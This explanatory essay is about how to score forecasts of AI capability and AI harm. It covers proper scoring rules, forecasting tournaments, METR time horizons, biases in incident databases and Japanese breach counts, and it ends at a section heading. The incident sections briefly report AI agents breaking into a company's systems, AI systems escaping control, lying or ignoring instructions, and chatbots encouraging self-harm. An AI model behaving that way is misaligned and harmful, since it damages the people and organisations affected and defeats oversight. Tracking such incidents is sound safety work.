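After a catastrophe, people look for whoever predicted it. Scoring forecasts only on the occasions when the disaster happened is a serious error, and it is common because uneventful years leave few records. (Lists of AI incidents have the same gap.)

Suppose a hazard has a 2% chance of striking each year and strikes twice in a century. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 30%.

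| Forecaster | Brier score in the 2 disaster years | Brier score over all 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2% | 0.96 | 0.020 |
| Always 30% | 0.49 | 0.098 |

The alarmist's score is twice as good in the disaster years but five times worse over the century. The Brier score is proper only when the verifier scores every forecast. If only disasters count, the score is (1 − p)² every time, and the best strategy is to predict a disaster with certainty every year. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) call this the *Forecaster's Dilemma* and show that it affects any proper score once the verifier selects cases by their outcome.

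Verifying only calm years is the opposite error and just as bad, because it rewards whoever always forecasts zero. Clark's test avoids both errors because the modellers fixed the five-year period before it began and she counted every season in it.

A verifier who cares mostly about extremes can still give them more weight. Lerch and colleagues recommend scores based on how much probability the forecast puts above a high threshold, whether or not the outcome exceeds it. For floods, the verifier would choose the threshold in advance and score every year against it, so that a forecaster loses points for false alarms as well as missed floods.

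## How forecasts about AI have scored

Confirming a modest change in the hurricane landfall rate may take 70 years of data. Forecasters of AI capabilities can get an answer within months, because a new model often settles a question years before most of them expected. Dozens of their questions now have answers, but nearly all are about what AI systems can do and very few are about harm.

### The 2022 tournament

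The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated with others of their own type, and finally joined a mixed group, revising their forecasts as they went. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

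By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
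| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Under the logarithmic score, the superforecasters' average penalty is 3.7 and the experts' is 2.2. If the four results are treated as independent, they were 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast language models improved, so they count as fewer than four separate tests. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the formula for river gauges makes them equivalent to 1.6 independent results, and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1.

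The experts may have looked better informed about AI because they expected fast change in technology generally, not because they understood AI better. They also expected faster change than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where progress was slower than either group forecast. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

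Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It probably beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

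The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast is hard to beat on such questions, so a combined score over all 38 hides the large misses on AI. Pooling two dissimilar islands similarly hides what forecasters know about each.

The Olympiad result is subject to selection bias. Participants forecast the year in which an AI would win gold, so the question could close by 2025 only if an AI had already won. Otherwise it would have been left out of the 38 questions, and forecasters who had expected a win by then would not yet have been penalized. The three benchmark questions do not have this bias because they asked for the best score by a fixed date.

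*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and the true scores fell far out in the upper tail of their forecast distributions.

### How fast the reference moved

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

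The growth rate changed as well as the level. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, worked out separate doubling times for 2024 and the first part of 2025.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original long-run trend | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 alone (Greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025 up to August (Greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5 times |
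| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

A forecaster who extended the original trend from March 2025 would have expected a horizon of about 7 hours in November 2026. In the climate examples, forecasters struggled to beat a trend baseline. Here the trend baseline was too low by a factor of nearly four, although that ratio is approximate because METR changed its tasks.

People who had noticed the faster trend often expected it to fade. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's first update of 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year but predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The predicted slowdown would come once developers were spending a sizeable share of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR's November estimate is still tenfold a year.

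The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. That is about four months of progress at the current pace, enough to change whether many one-year forecasts are judged correct.

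The same acceleration may not apply to everything AI does. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found it on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Developers had worked hardest on those subjects, where training is easier because computers can check the answers.

Epoch AI, a research group, also runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems. When Epoch launched the hardest set, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). When scores are this close to the maximum, forecasters have almost nothing left to predict. They have to move to a new benchmark, whose record is too short to provide a base rate.

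### The expert panel

The institute began a second project in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly questions about what AI will be able to do, who will adopt it and what effects it will have. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts (among them computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The institute recruited the panel, so the sample is more deliberate than that of an open web survey, but it is not a random sample of any profession.

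In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

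One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems. The four leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the standard error of its score is about 12 percentage points, so the result could overstate the jump. Even so, the 14% forecast was clearly too low, because it amounts to about two problems, fewer than the older models had solved together.

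The panel's forecast of METR's horizons is the clearest case of a stale rate. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted how long a task a model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

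Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and 31 December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's original estimate. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have given a forecast of about 7.5 hours. Panelists may have arrived at 3.4 by other reasoning, but applying the old rate to the right starting level gives the same result.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own answers to the panel's questions along with other people's. He had predicted 6 hours for the same quantity, which looked on track in October. On FrontierMath he had predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, which was bolder than most panelists, but the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the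 end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters had mostly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

The best score on a fixed benchmark can only rise, so it can pass a December forecast in May, but nobody can tell that a forecast was too high until the year is over. LEAP's early answers will therefore include a larger share of forecasts that were too low than the final set will. This bias can't explain misses as large as FrontierMath's, but it is a reason to be wary of any percentage calculated before December.

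Mathematics produced the largest surprise. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the panel's results, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the panel's two forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.49.

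Some of the panel's questions are hard to score. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to its scenario of rapid progress by 2030. But the question had asked what share of panelists would pick that scenario when the time came. Someone sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. After readers noticed, the institute corrected its report and its summary, *Introducing LEAP*.

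### A survey with one closing date

Every question in a 2025 survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, closed at the end of the year, which avoids the problem of early answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the survey's median forecasts with the outcomes. The last column below divides the forecast's error by the error of assuming no change, so a value under 100% means the forecast was closer to the outcome.

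| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error relative to no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 77% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 43% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 26% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 4% |
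| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 56% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 786% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well, with one estimate too high, two almost exact and two too low. Their forecasts of real-world outcomes were much less accurate. Revenue was nearly twice what they predicted, and public concern was less than a third of what they predicted.

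Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey started from $4.7 billion, OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, but the total by that December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would give at most $19 billion from the newer figure. Revenue grew almost fivefold, so correcting the starting figure would have removed only a small part of the error.

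The 421 respondents had volunteered, mostly after seeing the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Their success at forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to people who expected slower progress. But respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

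The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three levels rose. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% each time would score, but three cases are too few to judge the forecasters' skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. Forecasters had to predict OpenAI's decisions as well as its models' capabilities.

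### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The result depended on how the predictions were averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their overall estimate to about 75% in July, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts it at 70% to 90%.

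The scenario was still too low on one measure. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but by Todd's account Anthropic was earning about $65 billion then. A verifier can measure a scenario's pace but cannot give it a Brier score, because it describes a single path.

Greenblatt had also thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025, with horizons of 8 hours on METR's tasks by August. That would have meant three doublings in the five months after March. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but not nearly that fast.

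Public predictions by famous people look worse. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026, and four of them had predicted progress too early. For example, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky won the fifth, a bet on AI winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

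The ledger's compilers choose the loudest predictions, which leaves out most cautious ones, so the success rate of one in five applies to that selection and not to AI forecasters in general. The rate also depends on how they grade predictions. They graded Hinton's by the number of radiologists, which rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That shows that AI had not displaced radiologists, but not whether it read scans better than they did, which was the first half of his prediction.

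Todd thinks company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Developments they predicted would take six months usually took six to 18 months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the statistician Nate Silver said AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. By July 2026, a few months before even Cowen's range began, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The test favours the humans because it compares one model's forecast with the median of many superforecasters.

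### Dates that move between surveys

Most surveys about AI ask for dates that are decades away, so nobody can score them yet. A verifier can only track how the answers change from one survey to the next. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a similar survey one year earlier, that date was 2060.

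In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, about 28 years earlier.

Forecasters who use all the available evidence should not be able to guess which way their next revision will go. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that a forecaster is lagging behind events. The record is mixed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individual forecasters' dates for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. The dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026, when everyone who revised chose an earlier date. They were all reacting to the same new models,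 so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Survey results can also change because different people answer. LEAP can rule this out for 264 experts and superforecasters, who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of them changed their rating by no more than one point.

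### Harm that depends on a capability

Forecasts of harm from AI often estimate both whether AI will gain some ability and how likely the harm is if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (2025) took this approach to human-caused epidemics. Biology experts and superforecasters estimated the current yearly risk, and the yearly risk if AI models reached a certain level of expertise. Most expected that level to be years away, but models had already reached it.

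With C for the capability and H for the harm, the overall forecast is

P(H) = P(C) × P(H given C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(H without C)

As an invented example, suppose the yearly risk is 0.2% without the capability and 1% with it, and forecasters give the capability a 10% chance of arriving in time to matter this year. The overall risk is then 0.28%. Once the capability arrives, the same forecasters should say 1%, even if none of their other views have changed, because 0.28% relies on a base rate from weaker models.

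The institute's study tests only the first part, when the capability would arrive. Forecasters got that wrong, and a verifier can score the error. The estimate of harm given the capability is untested, and testing it against yearly outcomes would be very slow. If the true annual risk were 1%, it would take about 370 years on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 favoring 1% over 0.2%.

Other evidence on harm is just as limited. The tournament's resolved questions covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, climate technology and AI progress, but the AI results concern benchmarks and similar indicators rather than harm. OpenAI's risk levels describe what a model could help someone do, so they can rise without anyone being harmed.

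People who forecast capabilities well might still deserve more trust when they judge harm. The institute compared tournament participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Only 38 questions had resolved, many of them easy to get right by forecasting no change, so the institute could have missed a modest link.

The next large group of tournament questions closes in 2030. Some concern disasters, including the use of nuclear weapons and international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Most forecasts of existential risk for that year, however, were very low. If one person gave a catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030 and another gave it 0.1%, and no catastrophe occurred by then, the result would favour the second forecast by odds of only 1.009 to 1.

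## Scoring an AI risk outlook, step by step

It may take decades to score forecasts of AI catastrophe, but smaller AI incidents are common enough to count. A forecaster can publish the chance that the number of incidents will pass a threshold in the coming quarter or year, and a verifier can score the forecast soon after that period ends. The steps follow the same order as for a seasonal outlook, but the counts come from news stories and company disclosures instead of thermometers, and AI use can multiply within a year.

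### What to write down before the period begins

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for defining the event. A forecaster names the subject at risk, the opportunity (whatever exposes the subject to the harm), a countable risk event, and the timeframe. The paper's example is the number of conversations per calendar year in which a US user seeks a chatbot's help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

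Small differences in how a forecast defines an event can change whether it comes true. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, but OpenAI notified the European authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A forecast that a company would report such a breach to a regulator could therefore be correct for the EU but wrong for California.

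Take an invented database that recorded 10, 14, 20 and 28 break-ins by AI agents over the past four quarters, and a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of at least 30 next quarter. Before the quarter begins, the forecaster would publish a record like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | 30 or more incidents next quarter in which an AI agent enters a company's computers without permission |
| Source | One named database, with its version and the date on which the verifier will read it |
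| Counting rule | One attack counts once, however many companies it affects |
| Assumed rate | About 33 incidents a quarter, estimated on the first day of the quarter |
| Exposure | Hours of agent use, from developers' reports |
| Reference forecasts | Mean of the last four quarters, latest count, growth trend |
| Forecast | 70% |
| Revision triggers | A monthly count outside a stated range, a named capability, a change in the database's method |

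The date beside the assumed rate lets a verifier see later whether the forecaster misjudged the situation or relied on an old figure.

### The 70% forecast against its references

The four quarters average 18 incidents, and the latest had 28. Counts have doubled every two quarters, so the count would be about 40 next quarter if that trend continued. If incidents arrive independently, we can use each of these three numbers as the expected count in a Poisson distribution to calculate the probability of at least 30 incidents.

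| Forecast | Expected count | Chance of 30 or more | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of four quarters | 18 | 0.6% | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| Latest count | 28 | 38% | 0.384 | 0.144 |
| Growth trend | 40 | 96% | 0.002 | 0.922 |
| The forecaster | 33 | 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 |

If the quarter brings 30 or more incidents, the forecaster beats the mean and the latest count but loses to the trend. If it brings fewer, all three results reverse.

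The choice of reference appears to matter even more in the skill score. If the event happens, the forecaster's skill is 0.91 against the mean, 0.77 against the latest count and about −55 against the trend. Printing the raw scores as well stops a publisher from quoting only the 0.91.

One such event is only weak evidence for the trend over the forecaster, because it was 1.4 times as probable under the trend's 96% as under the forecaster's 70%. If those probabilities stayed the same every quarter, it would take ten consecutive quarters with counts of 30 or more to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the trend. The event is strong evidence against the mean, at more than 100 to 1, but three consecutive rises in the counts had already made the mean doubtful.

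Even those odds assume that incidents are independent. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a single product can generate many incidents and that databases may record related events separately. If the variance of the counts is three times their mean, the chances of 30 or more incidents become 7%, 40% and 83%, and the odds against the mean fall to about 10 to 1.

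A verifier learns more from the number of incidents than from a yes/no result. If 34 incidents occur, the yes/no result favours the trend over the latest count by 2.5 to 1, but a Poisson test on the number of incidents gives odds of only 1.1 to 1, because 34 is midway between the latest count of 28 and the trend forecast of 40. If 50 occur, the yes/no odds are still 2.5 to 1, but the Poisson odds exceed 300 to 1. Forecasters should therefore publish probabilities for a range of counts, which a verifier can score with the ranked probability score or the logarithmic score.

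### How far a trailing mean lags

The mean did badly because it describes the middle of the past year. If a rate doubles every d months, it now exceeds its mean over the last T months by a factor of

x / (1 − e^(−x)), where x = T ln 2 / d

If the incident rate doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure for the length of tasks AI can complete, the current rate would be about 2.6 times its twelve-month mean. It would be only 1.3 times its three-month mean, but that mean would rest on fewer incidents. Yearly outlooks would be furthest off, because the coming year would bring ten times as many incidents as the past one.

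These factors apply only if incidents grow as fast as METR's time horizons, which nobody has shown. A forecaster has to estimate how fast incidents themselves are growing, which requires finding out what the incident counts measure.

### Dividing by exposure

Suppose agents worked 1.0, 1.5, 2.2 and 3.3 million hours in the four quarters. Incidents per million hours then fell from 10 to 9.3, 9.1 and 8.5, while the number of incidents nearly tripled. Forecasts based on the latest count and on the growth trend now differ mainly in how much future use they assume. If use stays at 3.3 million hours, the latest rate gives 28 incidents. If use grows by half and the rate falls to 8, there will be about 40. A forecaster who knows the developers' plans can judge which is more likely.

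Mengesha and colleagues tried this with the chatbot conversations about self-harm. They estimated that US users had 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, while harmful replies grew from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of harmful replies rose by a factor of 1.7, but the share of conversations that included one fell from 60% to 33%.

That drop depends on one company's data. OpenAI published how often its models gave undesired responses, and Mengesha and colleagues applied those rates to every other chatbot, although OpenAI's share of users was declining. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two, they gave a 59% chance that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew, and a 10% chance that both had risen. They could not tell for the remaining 32% or so.

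Usage also explains much of what happened with self-driving cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that media-reported incidents were flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while the number per million autonomous miles in California declined. The decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, finds that AI use is rising substantially faster than a broader index of incidents. But it describes one of the index's sources as probably subject to heavy underreporting, which would make AI look safer than it is.

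Deliberate attacks may have no usable denominator. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts mostly go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues left cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassified for this reason.

The OECD divides its incident counts by the volume of AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), by OECD researchers, reported that this ratio was stable, and the OECD website now describes incidents as a declining share. Dividing by news volume corrects for how much journalists cover AI but not for how much people use it. If stories about AI investment doubled, the share of incidents would drop even though nobody was safer.

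### What incident databases collect

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, keep a record of it and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the incidents reaching each filter got through, the database would hold 1.6% of all incidents. If journalists then became more interested in AI stories and three-quarters got through the reporting filter, the count would rise by half with no change in harm.

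The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people who send in articles, which editors group into incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, almost all from English-language articles. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, reports that incident databases over-represent large AI companies.

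The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to group news articles into events and language models to label each event as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly cause harm) or unrelated, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The software adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles about the same event are likely to become a separate entry. The OECD adopted this method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries, so a count for 2023 can depend on when a verifier downloads it.

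AIM also records stories that are not incidents. The UK government-funded Loss of Control Observatory counted more than 300 cases of AI systems escaping control, lying or ignoring instructions in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). AIM listed this news as a separate entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) records a survey as an incident because 59.2% of respondents had experienced AI-driven social engineering.

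Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases of chatbots and self-harm. The growth from 2024 to 2025 depended on what they counted.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Separate cases in AIM, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Harm estimated from AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

The figure in the last row is so large mostly because of two AIID entries. One covers OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covers an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

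California allows a rare check on the news-based counts because companies testing self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with AIID's monthly incidents since 2019 and found a correlation of only 0.12. Shifting one series by two months raised it to 0.20, but this was not statistically significant. Some of the mismatch arises because AIID also includes Teslas with human drivers and a few incidents in other states. Even so, a forecaster who used AIID to track collisions in California would have learned almost nothing about them.

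The self-driving incidents reached AIID an average of 170 days after they happened, so the newest quarter's count tends to be too low, which also lowers the trend. A verifier can reduce this problem by taking every quarter's count the same length of time after the quarter ends.

Disclosure by AI companies can change the number of known incidents overnight. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models and revealed six more incidents (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Later that month, the number of publicly known agent incidents jumped from dozens to tens of thousands after a report by the news site Axios. Most had caused no known harm in the real world (Marcus 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). The jump shows how little the public had known, and a trend line fitted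 through it would be meaningless.

### Japan's breach reports

Japanese companies must report personal data breaches to the regulator within three to five days of discovering them, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), so these counts do not depend on press coverage. The figures below come from *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, the Personal Information Protection Commission's table of recent leaks caused by unauthorised access.

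| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Breaches affecting over 1 million people | Number of people unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | 514 | 5.6 | 7 | 6% |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 5% |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 6% |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 19% |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 24% |

A forecaster who used the April–September average would have expected 110 reports in the first 16 days of October. September's rate gives 162, and extending the growth since July gives about 190. All three are far below 830.

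The daily rate in October was nine times the spring rate. To separate more events from more reporting, a verifier can break the count into factors:

reports = companies × breaches per company × share reported × reports per breach

Growth in the number of companies cannot explain a ninefold rise in half a year. A rise in the share of leaks reported is harder to rule out, because alarming news may have prompted companies to check their systems and report leaks they would once have missed. Large breaches are harder for companies to overlook or hide, and their daily rate rose about 18-fold, which points to a real increase. But there were only seven large breaches in spring, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 7 to 50.

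Part of the rise probably comes from more reports per breach. The Commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same event, and an attack on one cloud provider can expose many of its customers. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that an attack on a single service, KARTE, on 13 November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each of them filed a report, that attack alone would produce more reports than the Commission received from April to mid-October. A private survey found only 237 breach cases in all of November, so it must count such attacks differently. It also found a surge from October, with cases at cloud providers rising from under ten a month before the autumn to 52 in November.

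Japan therefore had many more breached companies in October, but these figures cannot show how many more attacks there were. The number of people affected is a worse guide because many people are counted more than once. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts the total at about twice the country's population.

The Commission's table also has no column for AI. Observers think attackers used AI in many of these breaches, but a forecaster could not use the table to score a prediction about "AI-enabled breaches." A safer approach is to predict all reported breaches and treat the share due to AI as a separate question.

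### Does harm follow capability?

Japan's police confirmed 123 ransomware attacks in the first half of 2026, only seven more than a year earlier (Jiji Press, *Ransomware Cases in Japan Hit Record High in Jan.-June*, 2026). METR's time horizons grew several-fold over that year. If AI largely caused the October breaches, its effect on Japanese cybercrime was small for a long time and then became large within weeks, which doesn't fit a smooth link between capability and harm. The police figures for the second half of 2026 will be a check that doesn't depend on companies' reports to the Commission.

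A forecaster can test the link by adding two reference forecasts, one assuming that incidents per hour of use stay constant and the other that they rise in proportion to the time horizon. In the invented database, incidents per hour fell by 15% over nine months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would have grown 5.7-fold over that period, so the proportional reference would have predicted far too many incidents. Other kinds of harm might give the opposite result, so each needs its own test.

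Splitting the forecast into capability and harm, as the biosecurity study did, lets a verifier see which part was wrong. Suppose the 70% comes from a 60% chance that developers release a model with a named hacking ability before the quarter begins, a 90% chance of 30 or more incidents if they do, and a 40% chance if they don't:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

If the model arrives and the incidents follow, the logarithmic penalty is 0.74 for the capability forecast and 0.15 for the harm forecast. These add up to 0.89, the penalty for giving the whole sequence a 54% chance. Brier scores do not add up this way. The 40% forecast is not scored because its condition was not met.

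### Scoring by period and revising

A verifier should score each year separately, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel, and start a new period whenever the database's method or the event's definition changes.

Common and rare events also need separate scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events with a 50% base rate and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who gets every rare-event question right but knows nothing about the common events has a Brier score of about 0.125. Another, who knows nothing about the rare events but has some skill on the common ones, scores about 0.10. The second score is lower, and therefore better, although someone worried about disasters would much prefer the first forecaster.

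For rare events, a few mistakes in recording outcomes can affect scores as much as the forecasts do. If an event has a 1% chance and the verifier records 2% of non-events as events, the observed frequency will be about 3%. A forecaster who states 3% will then score better than one who states the true probability.

The forecaster should state in advance what would trigger a revision. The 70% forecast is based on a rate of about 33 incidents a quarter, or 11 a month. At that rate, the first month has a 3% chance of bringing 18 or more incidents and a 4% chance of bringing five or fewer, so either result is a reasonable trigger. If the rate tripled, the monthly count would almost always reach 18, but if it rose by 50%, the count would fall short of 18 about 60% of the time. The forecaster should also revise the forecast if the named model is released or if use differs greatly from the assumed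 level.

The old and new forecasts both stay in the record with their own dates, and the verifier scores each one. The odds correction is enough if only the base rate has changed, but if attackers have new tools, the forecaster should estimate the probability from scratch.

### Where the climate comparison fails

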